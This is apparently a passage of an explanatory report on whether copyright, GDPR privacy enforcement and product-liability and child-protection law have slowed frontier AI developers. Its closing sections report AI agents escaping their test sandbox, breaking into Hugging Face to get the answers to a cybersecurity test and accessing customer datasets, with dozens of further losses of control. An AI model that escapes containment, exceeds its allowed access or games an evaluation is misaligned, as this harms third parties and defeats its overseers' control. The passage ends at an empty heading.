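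In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the photo agency dropped its training claim during the trial because it could not show that Stability had trained its image generator in Britain. Getty still argued that the model itself was an infringing copy that Stability had imported into the country. The High Court disagreed because the model did not store the photographs, and Getty won only a narrow trademark point. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on whether a model can be an infringing copy.

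### What licenses cost

Developers have also been paying for permission to use content. The Wall Street Journal valued OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp at more than $250 million over five years, and Amazon's 2025 agreement with the Times at $20 million to $25 million a year. Reuters reported that Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year. Together these deals cost roughly $135 million a year, a little more than Anthropic now spends on compute in a day.

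The best-known price for licensing books is from HarperCollins, which in 2024 offered some of its authors a deal worth $5,000 per title for three years, split evenly between author and publisher. Anthropic paid about $3,000 a book for having pirated its library, less than a license at that rate would have cost.

Such prices are low compared with the cost of the writing. According to PPC Land, the Times spends close to $2 billion a year to produce about half a million works, or about $4,000 each. Its license to Amazon brings in about 1% of that $2 billion. Publishers are negotiating without knowing whether developers need their permission, which presumably holds prices down. Publishers would lose much of their bargaining power if Stein rules that training is fair use, and prices should rise if he rules that it isn't.

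Copyright holders sometimes invest in the developers that license their work. Disney agreed in December 2025 to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to let OpenAI's video generator use Disney characters, according to LexisNexis.

### Has a claim ever delayed a training run?

The clearest examples of retraining come from music generators, which use far less computing power than frontier models. Universal Music settled with the start-up Udio in October 2025. According to Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025*, the two planned a new service using a model trained only on licensed music. Warner Music settled with Udio's competitor Suno, which said it would retire its existing models once licensed ones were ready.

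The public evidence shows frontier developers changing where they get their training data. Court records in *Bartz* show that Anthropic's staff had become "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books, for legal reasons, before any author sued. In early 2024, the company hired a former head of Google's book-scanning project to obtain books by other means, and he turned to buying and scanning them. This cost many millions of dollars and may also have taken extra time, but the records don't describe any model being delayed by it.

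Meta, by contrast, used pirated books. Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic in March 2025 that Meta employees had found licensing "unreasonably expensive" and slow, with one manager complaining that suppliers took more than four weeks to deliver data. This gives a rough idea of how long licensing takes, at least for data that somebody is ready to sell. A few weeks' wait matters little if the developer orders the data while it is still running experiments for the next model.

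Developers don't publish their training schedules, so their lawyers may have kept a dataset out of a large training run, or delayed a run, without outsiders knowing. Some models may also be slightly worse than they would have been with more text. But a long delay seems unlikely, because compute has kept growing at the companies that copyright owners have sued most. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year while it settled *Bartz* and fought several other suits. In one of those suits, music publishers are seeking more than $3 billion over 20,000 songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*.

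### What an injunction or a lost appeal could do

So far, copyright has only cost developers money. It might yet slow the frontier, mainly because a court could effectively prohibit training on unlicensed work. A settlement covers one developer, one group of owners and past conduct. But if Stein finds that training on news articles is not fair use, and the appeals court in New York agrees, nearly every American developer would face the same problem at once, so none could pull ahead while a rival was in court. Developers that kept training without licenses would find it hard to deny that their infringement was willful, and the maximum of $150,000 per work would apply to newly copied texts. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) warned that a victory for the Times could "wreak havoc" on the industry's business models.

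Besides money, the Times's original complaint sought the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that contain its work. Before ordering a model destroyed as an infringing copy, an American judge would probably have to find, as the Munich court did, that the model itself contains copies of protected work. To prevent such a finding, OpenAI has presented figures on how rarely its models reproduce articles.

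There are good reasons to doubt that a judge would go so far. The Justice Department has told Stein that training on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Stein would have to weigh the public interest before granting an injunction, and he could set a royalty instead. An appeals court could also suspend any order while it heard the case. Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026) describes judges as converging on the view that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, though they disagree sharply on other issues.

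Litigation is also slow. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020, and more than six years later the courts have yet to settle what Ross owes. If an appeal in the Times case lasted until 2028, the models named in the complaint would be obsolete, and an order to destroy them would do OpenAI little harm. An order covering the training data would matter much more, because developers reuse data from one model to the next.

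### Could other data fill the gap?

In evidence published in January 2024, OpenAI told a UK House of Lords committee that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". OpenAI was arguing for a copyright exception, but the claim is plausible for the models of that period.

No single plaintiff could leave a developer short of text by withdrawing its work, but a ruling that covered all copyrighted writing could. The 6.3 million news articles that the publishers trace to OpenAI's training would come to about 6 billion tokens, if they average 1,000 tokens each. That is less than 0.1% of the roughly ten trillion tokens of high-quality text on the public internet. The books in the *Bartz* settlement might hold 60 billion tokens, and the seven million pirated copies, including duplicates, might hold about 900 billion.

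Licenses could replace much of it. At the HarperCollins rate, all 482,000 books in the settlement would cost $2.4 billion for three years, or $800 million a year, about 2% of what Anthropic now spends on compute. Finding and signing up hundreds of thousands of copyright owners would be harder, and some would refuse at any price. If a higher court held that training was not fair use, a developer would need permission to train even on books it had bought and scanned, as Anthropic did. Alsup approved the scanning only as a change of format and judged the training separately.

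Public-domain and openly licensed text is a weaker substitute. Kandpal and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of it for *The Common Pile v0.1* and trained two small models on it. The models performed about as well as Meta's first two generations of Llama, released in 2023, at the same size and with similar amounts of compute. The experiment doesn't show how well a frontier model would perform if trained on the same text.

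Developers can also have models write training data. Shumailov and colleagues showed in Nature in 2024 that models get steadily worse when each generation trains only on the output of the one before. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that the damage stays limited if developers keep the original human text and add synthetic text to it. For mathematics and programming, a developer can set problems whose answers a computer can check, then train the model on its own successful attempts. This requires very little writing by other people. Knowledge of recent events, or of how people write, is harder to get this way.

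All of these substitutes work much better for a developer that still has its old models. If a court barred only new copying, OpenAI could keep improving its existing models and use them to write synthetic data while it bought licenses. An order to destroy the models as well would take away both its starting point and its best source of replacement text.

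## Has privacy law held back frontier developers or only smaller firms?

A developer that licensed every text it trained on could still break privacy law, because a publisher can't give permission on behalf of the people its articles mention. The most influential privacy law is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018. It applies to companies anywhere in the world that offer goods or services to people in the EU. Its maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater.

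European regulators have used the GDPR to take a chatbot offline for weeks and to keep some data out of training for most of a year. There is no public evidence that these actions delayed any frontier model. Start-ups and small app developers seem to have struggled more with the law.

### What the GDPR requires of a developer

The GDPR defines personal data as any information about an identifiable person, so text scraped from the web contains a great deal of it. A company needs a legal basis to use this data. Consent is one of the six legal bases, but no developer can ask everyone mentioned on billions of web pages. Developers usually rely on "legitimate interests" instead. This basis lets a company use data without consent if it has a legitimate purpose and needs the data for that purpose, and if the rights and interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own.

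Nobody can be sure in advance how a regulator will strike that balance. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) note in *Privacy & market concentration* that regulators discouraged websites from relying on legitimate interests. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted in Opinion 28/2024 that legitimate interests can be a legal basis for AI training, but left the national regulators to judge each case.

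When a company relies on legitimate interests to use personal data, people have a right to object. A social network can comply fairly easily before training by leaving out the posts of anyone who has objected. Complying is harder with scraped text, since thousands of people may share a name that appears on a web page.

The right to erasure is hardest to apply after a model has been trained. A developer can delete someone's data from its training set, but training has already adjusted billions of numbers inside the model, and the only dependable way to undo that person's contribution is to retrain the model without it. In practice, developers filter the model's answers and leave the data out of the next model. A regulator that rejected this approach could cause a significant delay, and the Board's opinion lists deleting a model among the possible remedies for unlawful training. In 2021 the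 US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a small photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' photos. No regulator has publicly ordered a frontier developer to do the same.

### Italy's block and fine

On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Italian privacy regulator, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI cut off access in Italy. The Garante set out its conditions for lifting the ban on April 11, and OpenAI restored service on April 28, about four weeks after cutting it off.

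The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded to Italy's block within weeks by publishing a privacy notice, letting people opt out of having their data used for training, and adding an age check. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before the block, and the order did not prevent it from working on a successor in California.

The fine came much later, in December 2024. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reported that the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because it had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. The fine equaled about 11 hours of OpenAI's spending that year.

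OpenAI never had to pay the fine imposed by the Garante, Italy's data protection regulator. On March 18, 2026, a court in Rome annulled the decision because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the EU answers mainly to that country's regulator. The Irish regulator had become OpenAI's lead regulator in February 2024, nine months before the Garante adopted its decision. According to PPC Land, the court did not consider whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training, which leaves that question to the Irish regulator. The Cross-Border Data Forum calls the annulled decision the only final GDPR ruling in Europe on the launch of generative AI.

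Large GDPR fines often go unpaid for years. According to PPC Land, the privacy group noyb claims that major companies had paid only 0.6% of the fines the Irish regulator imposed on them, with billions of euros still under appeal. Leading developers could afford even the maximum fine of 4% of a year's revenue. For Anthropic, that would be about $1.9 billion at the rate of revenue it reported for the second quarter of 2026, or 1.4% of the money it had on hand.

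### Training on Europeans' posts

Meta faced the longest interruption to training. In March 2024 it told the Irish Data Protection Commission that it planned to train its language models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in Europe. It meant to start in late June. The privacy group noyb complained to 11 national regulators, according to ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*. On June 14 Meta agreed to the Irish regulator's request to delay the training.

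The Irish regulator then asked the European Data Protection Board for the opinion that the Board issued in December. Meta revised its plans and began training on the posts on May 27, 2025, 11 months later than first planned. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), Meta had by then given users longer notice and an easier objection form, and had added steps to remove identifying details from the data and filter the models' output. A few days before training began, a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop it.

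Meta kept training other models while it waited to use the European posts, releasing Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025. The posts might have made these models better, but Meta's own case for using them was mostly about local knowledge. Writing for the company in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*, Fratta (2024) argued that models trained without them would misunderstand regional languages, cultures and trending topics. Those gaps would matter to European users, but they probably wouldn't delay the models' progress in mathematics or programming.

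Other companies had less trouble. In August 2024 the Irish regulator went to court to stop the social network X from using Europeans' public posts to train xAI's chatbot, Grok. X agreed to suspend the practice, and the case ended in September. xAI released Grok-2 that August and Grok 3 in February 2025. The regulator opened a new inquiry into Grok's training data in April 2025.

LinkedIn told Ireland's Data Protection Commission in March 2025 that it wanted to start training on members' data in early November, and it kept to that date after agreeing to use less data, from a shorter period. In its *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025), the regulator stressed that it had not approved the training or found it lawful, but said it saw no need to intervene further for now. Developers seem to lose less time when they consult the regulator early, though LinkedIn also had the European Data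 Protection Board's opinion to work from, which Meta did not have in 2024.

### Products that reached Europe late

In each of the following cases, the company released its product later in the EU, or not at all, but did not delay training the model. People often cite late European releases, the most visible sign of regulation, as proof that it slows AI.

| Product | First release elsewhere | Release in the EU | What happened to the model |
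| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Google moved Bard to a newer model in May, while Europeans were waiting |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 | Anthropic released the Claude 3 models in March 2024 |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Meta released Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 in 2024 |
| Llama 3.2 models that can interpret images | September 2024 | Meta's license excluded users based in the EU | Meta had already finished them |
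| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Europeans got a model that OpenAI had already finished |

Privacy law played a part in the first case, since Google delayed Bard's European launch after the Irish regulator asked for more information. The reasons for the others are less clear, and other EU laws, such as the AI Act, may have contributed. Eulerpool reported that Meta blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" for withholding its image-reading models.

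Meta's claim that it couldn't launch its assistant in Europe without local data deserves some skepticism. Fratta made the claim in June 2024, writing that Meta could otherwise offer only a "second-rate experience". But Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) describes a successful European launch in March 2025, two months before the company began training on Europeans' posts.

A late release can still reduce a developer's revenue, and so the compute it can buy. Anthropic had no European customers for its website for ten months, when it had much less money than it has now. If this slowed its training, the effect was too small for outsiders to see.

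### Start-ups and small apps

Economists have measured the GDPR's effects on ordinary businesses in some detail. In *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) summarize their research on venture deals between 2014 and 2019. They compared the change in the number of deals in the EU with the change in the United States, so that a worldwide boom or slump would not distort the result. After the GDPR took effect, the monthly number of deals for EU ventures fell by 26.1% relative to American ones. First funding rounds fell by 17.8%. Deals with foreign investors fell by 22.2%, and deals with investors from the venture's own country fell by 12.1%.

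Young firms did worse than average. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports a 30.3% fall for ventures up to three years old. But these figures compare Europe with America, so if an investor moved money from Berlin to Boston, the gap would widen by more than Europe lost. Some of that money may have gone to American AI companies.

The most dramatic claim is that the GDPR drove out about a third of the apps available on Google's Play Store and cut the number of new ones by 47.2%. It comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. Most of the apps that left had few users. The missing new ones may have been a greater loss, because developers can't tell beforehand which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that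 reached 10,000 installations fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall.

A response from the University of Oxford (2022) disputed that the GDPR was the cause. Google had begun its first big purge of outdated and low-quality apps around the same time, and more than 116,000 apps vanished in a single day almost two months before the GDPR took effect. The total number of apps on Apple's store had no comparable drop. This is a strong objection to the figure for departing apps, but a weaker one to the figure for new apps. Janßen and colleagues found that new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's purge can't explain. However, the GDPR covers apps from anywhere if Europeans use them, so there was no good comparison group, and something else may have reduced new apps on both stores.

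Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had finished an app but decided not to launch it.

### Why large firms do better

Large companies can gain customers from a privacy law even when it raises their own costs. Johnson and colleagues studied more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, visiting each one as if from France and recording which outside vendors it used for advertising, hosting, audience measurement and similar services. One week after the GDPR took effect, the websites had cut their use of vendors by 15%. They tended to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Website owners worried about legal risk may prefer a vendor with a large compliance department, or one with a better product.

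Most of this effect disappeared by the end of 2018, though concentration in advertising was still 6.3% higher. Regulators issued few fines that year, which may be why websites went back to using more vendors. Website vendors also keep changing, so comparisons over several months are less reliable than the figures for the first week.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) is the most useful study for AI because it covers both data and computing. It uses a large cloud-computing provider's records on tens of thousands of firms between 2015 and 2021. Two years after the GDPR took effect, European firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computation than comparable American firms. The paper estimates that the law raised the cost of data by 22% on average, and by less for larger firms and those that used computation more intensively.

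Data is a small part of most businesses' spending, so total production costs rose by only 0.1–0.6%, with software firms at the top of that range. Across the industries in the study, the extra cost still came to €18.1 billion a year.

Many compliance costs don't grow in proportion to a company's size. A start-up and a large company may both need a data protection officer, risk assessments and a way to answer requests from the public. Demirer and colleagues cite survey estimates of compliance costs that range from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for large ones. The smaller sum could use up much of a start-up's first funding round, while the larger would have been 0.7% of Anthropic's expenses in 2025.

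### How far the findings apply to frontier AI

The cost increase that software firms faced in the cloud study would barely affect a frontier developer. If Anthropic's total costs had risen by 0.6% in 2025 and it had cut spending on compute to cover the increase, it would have fallen a little over two days behind, by the formula given earlier. The comparison is rough because Demirer and colleagues left multinational companies out of their sample, and because training a model on scraped text is very different from storing customer records.

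Apps and websites also use personal data differently from language model developers. More than two-thirds of app revenue came from advertising in the years Janßen and colleagues studied, and advertisers pay more when they know who will see an ad, so an app that removed personal details from its advertising data would lose income. A language model developer needs text from which the model can learn about language and the world, and can remove many names, addresses and phone numbers from that text without losing much of what the model is meant to learn.

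The studies also measure different outcomes. Halving the number of new apps may well reduce the number of good ones, because thousands of small developers are each trying something different. The pace of frontier AI depends on a handful of companies, and none is likely to give up over the price of a risk assessment. The GDPR may have made it harder for a European competitor to emerge, but that would not delay the American leaders.

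In the cloud study, firms that cut back on data also cut back on computation, because the two were worth more together. If that held for frontier training, privacy law could hold back frontier developers, because they could not make up for lost data just by buying chips. But AI developers can use chips to produce synthetic data, which the firms in the study mostly had no reason to do.

The studies may also understate the risk to frontier developers. None of the firms studied faced anything comparable to an order to delete a model that had taken months to train. Regulators have also concentrated on the best-known AI developers, so small developers may be much less likely to face an investigation, even though they pay more for compliance relative to their size.

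### Europe's proposed changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening these rules through the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and several other laws. Supporters of such changes point to the cost of data. PPC Land quotes Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, as saying that the GDPR has made data about 20% more expensive for European firms than for American ones. Demirer and colleagues estimated a similar increase in the cost of data, but found a far smaller effect on total costs.

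The EU's member states agreed on their version on October 21, 2026. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a new article that would expressly allow companies to develop and operate AI using personal data on the basis of legitimate interests. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that people would keep their right to object. The member states rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data, which would have exempted some data from the law. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the agreement, and noyb, which had complained about Meta, called it "digital expropriation".

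As of December 2026, the change is not law. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the member states and the Commission. Its political groups were still far from agreement in October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

The new article would probably not speed up training much, because developers already rely on legitimate interests. It would mainly make a court or regulator less likely to declare the whole practice unlawful. If the proposal fails, that risk remains, and the Irish regulator could still decide whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training ChatGPT.

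## Do product-safety and child-protection rules affect training or only products?

A developer that obtained all its training text lawfully can still owe damages when its model hurts someone. Several of the lawsuits so far concern teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Companies have responded by changing their products, usually within weeks or months, and there is no public evidence that these changes delayed a frontier training run. But in the second half of 2026, states and nonprofits began asking judges to control how developers build and test models before release. No judge had granted such a request by mid-November.

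### How product liability works

Product liability makes companies pay for injuries their defective goods cause. In most American states, an injured person can sue in strict liability, which means the seller may owe damages even if it took reasonable care. The person must prove that the product was defective, that the defect caused an injury, and that the injury led to losses a court can put a price on.

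A defect can be a flaw in one item, a dangerous design shared by every item, or a missing warning. Chatbot cases are mostly about design and warnings, since millions of people use the same model. Plaintiffs usually have to show that a safer design was feasible. This gets easier as companies add safeguards, because plaintiffs can point to the ones a competitor already uses.

Causation is often harder to prove. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died that April, sued OpenAI over his months of conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. OpenAI replied that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

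Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot is a product or a form of speech, which the First Amendment protects. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let a mother's product-liability claims against the companion-chatbot company Character.AI go ahead to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. Other courts don't have to follow that ruling, and the question is still being argued. In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, a victim's widow has asked a federal court to reject OpenAI's free speech defense (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

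Strict liability normally starts with a sale or another commercial release, partly because a company that profits from putting goods on the market can spread the cost of injuries across its customers. A model that only the developer's staff can use has no customers, so it rarely gives anyone a product-liability claim.

Decisions made during development can still matter as evidence. Raine's parents allege that OpenAI cut months of safety testing for its GPT-4o model to a week to launch before Google. If a jury believed them, OpenAI would owe damages for the chatbot it released, but could begin its next training run without delay.

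### European rules

From December 9, 2026, EU member states must apply a new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985. The new directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. Member states can no longer cap a producer's total liability for identical products, which the old directive allowed if the cap was at least €70 million.

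The directive also makes cases easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. A developer that can't explain why its chatbot gave a particular answer might then have to prove that the answer didn't cause the harm.

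All this could make releasing a chatbot in Europe more expensive. It gives developers much less reason to train fewer models, because a producer can avoid liability by showing that it never put the product on the market or into service. Only natural persons can claim, so a company would have to rely on other laws if an AI agent broke into its servers.

The EU AI Act imposes duties before any harm occurs. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. In 2026 the EU postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

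The delay helps companies that sell hiring or credit software more than it helps frontier developers. A general-purpose model isn't high-risk just because someone could build a hiring tool with it, and most of the duties fall on whoever sells the tool. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The delay temporarily weakens the new directive, though, because courts must presume a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the injury in question, and the delayed rules can't trigger that presumption until they apply.

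The Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability, which would have made it easier to sue for negligence, but withdrew it in 2025.

### American liability bills

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would define AI systems as products under federal law. People could sue developers for unsafe design, inadequate warnings or broken promises about safety, and the federal and state governments could sue too. The bill would settle whether AI systems are products, which Conway decided for one case. It would still cover only injuries from systems that people use and would not limit training.

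By contrast, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from some lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems, provided the developers publish technical information about their models. Developers already have most of the documents they would need to meet that condition.

California has enacted a narrower rule that could matter more to frontier developers. Since January 2026, AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or argue that they took reasonable care, but they can't treat an agent's decision as if an unrelated person had made it. The rule applies whether or not the defendant was selling the agent.

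### Closing a chatbot to teenagers

The main example of a company giving up a product is Character.AI, which lets users talk with invented characters and no longer offers minors open-ended chat. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, the plaintiff in Conway's case, sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the characters. The company first added warnings and a separate model for teenagers. On October 29, 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. It limited them to two hours a day, then removed their access on November 25.

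The company said fewer than 10% of its users were minors, so it kept most of its business. In January 2026 it and Google, which had hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

The withdrawal couldn't have delayed a frontier model, because Character.AI had stopped trying to build one before the first lawsuit over a teenager's death. The company gave up training large language models from scratch after Google paid $2.7 billion in August 2024 to license its technology and hire its founders. Its interim chief executive told the Financial Times that the race to build such models had become too expensive.

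OpenAI is a better test, since it had both a very popular chatbot and frontier models in training. It introduced parental controls on September 29, 2025, about five weeks after the Raine suit. In January 2026 it began predicting from users' behavior whether they were under 18 and applying stricter settings if so. Adults mistaken for minors can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

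OpenAI also changed its main model, GPT-5. In October 2025 it reported that work with more than 170 clinicians had improved how the model responded to people in distress, reducing unsatisfactory answers by 65–80%. This was training in a sense, but it refined an existing model. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* notes that OpenAI has cited such improvements when denying wrongdoing in similar cases. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December, so any delay was too short for outsiders to notice.

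| Company | What prompted the change | What the company changed | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Character.AI | Garcia's suit, October 2024, and later suits | Ended open-ended chat for minors | 13 months |
| OpenAI | The Raine suit, August 2025 | Added parental controls, then age prediction | 5 weeks for the controls, 5 months for age prediction |
| Meta | Reports in August 2025 that its rules let chatbots flirt with children | Suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters | 5 months |
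| xAI | Users making sexualized images of women and children with Grok, from late December 2025 | Restricted the editing of photos of real people | About 3 weeks |

OpenAI, Meta and xAI have not published what their product-safety and child-protection changes cost. Building age checks takes engineers' time that could go to improving training runs, but these companies employ enough people to do both. Losing young users is the effect most likely to matter to their budgets, because those users may become paying customers as adults.

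### Chatbot laws and age checks

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires operators to remind teenagers every three hours to take a break, which costs almost nothing and would be easier than risking damages. If an operator violated the law once for each of a million young Californians, and all of them could show that the violation had injured them, the minimum award of $1,000 each would total $1 billion, or about 3% of OpenAI's costs in 2025.

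California's legislature also passed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the bots were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or posing certain other dangers. No developer can promise that a language model is incapable of these things. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on the day he signed SB 243, arguing that AB 1064 might amount to a ban on minors' use of these products.

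Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act the day before Character.AI announced its withdrawal. As introduced, the bill would ban companies nationwide from offering AI companions to minors and require chatbot providers to verify every user's age by a more reliable method than asking for a birth date. A company that knowingly or recklessly offered a chatbot that encouraged suicide or drew minors into sexual conversation could face a fine of up to $100,000. Congress could also use a federal law to override stricter state laws.

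Suppose an age check cost $1 and OpenAI had to check 100 million Americans. The total would be $100 million, about 0.3% of the company's 2025 costs. Some adults would leave rather than show identification, and collecting documents creates a privacy risk. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had accessed about 70,000 users' identity photos through a contractor. A small chatbot company might well bar minors or shut down, but OpenAI and Google would probably check ages and keep operating.

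### Florida's request to stop new models

One child-protection case now extends to development. On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims including negligence, strict liability, deceptive practices and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The state also wants Altman to pay personally. *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned the case to state court in September.

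On September 28, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the state court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) describes his requests, which are mostly about the product. He wants OpenAI to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, stop collecting young children's data without parental consent, and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations. But he also asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. He argued that Altman, who had spoken in favor of slowing down, should support the request.

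A judge could grant most of that list without affecting a training run. Barring new models would be a much bigger step. In its original complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office asked the court to end OpenAI's harmful practices "in the State of Florida", and OpenAI develops its models in California. A Florida judge may hesitate to supervise research in California to protect children who use a chatbot in Florida, particularly if keeping those children off the chatbot would be enough.

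The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. In the same report, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training of its most capable models after Florida's filing. But in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI dates the pause from September 20 to October 1 and explains that a research model had gained limited internet access. The pause began eight days before Uthmeier filed his motion, so it doesn't prove that a lawsuit can stop frontier training. His June lawsuit may have made OpenAI more cautious, but the security failure is the likelier cause.

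### California v. OpenAI

California's case concerns models that OpenAI was still testing. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it days later from Hugging Face. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test and found that they had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

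KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that California's catastrophic-risk law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. The law requires a developer that loses control of a model to report it if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and no one died or was injured in this case. In August, a group of fifteen other states led by the Iowa Attorney General's Office demanded explanations from OpenAI.

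On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company under two much older and broader laws. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets the state stop conduct that interferes with a community's shared rights. Officials have traditionally used it against problems such as polluting factories.

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta's office argues that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models during experiments, tested them in an environment with known weaknesses, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of misleading customers by promising secure and closely monitored tests. The complaint does not include a product-liability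 claim.

Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, describes another complaint, that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages. According to Xinhua, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had made only 27 of these cases public. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has found, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

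### What the remedies would cost

Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two would together owe $400,000, about what OpenAI spent every six minutes in 2025.

A judge could count violations very differently, especially for misleading statements that reached many people. In 2020 a California court ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million in penalties for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh, counting about 275,000 violations at $1,250 each. An appeals court later cut the total to $302 million. A penalty of that size would equal about three days of OpenAI's spending in 2025.

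Bonta also wants OpenAI to return money or property it obtained improperly and give up profits from the alleged violations. Any profits from testing an unreleased model are hard to determine. A court might instead base the amount on sales to customers who relied on OpenAI's safety promises, which would be a much larger sum but would still leave the company free to train models.

An injunction is the remedy that could delay OpenAI. The company could obey an order about misleading statements by rewriting them. An order about nuisance might require more isolated test environments, constant monitoring or outside inspection, and a judge could stop certain tests until these were in place. The length of the delay would depend on how much OpenAI had already done. By November it had introduced more isolation, tighter internet restrictions and extra monitoring, so an order to do the same things would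 add little delay. Requiring a court-appointed expert to approve each large experiment could slow it a great deal.

### Can ordinary liability reach internal testing?

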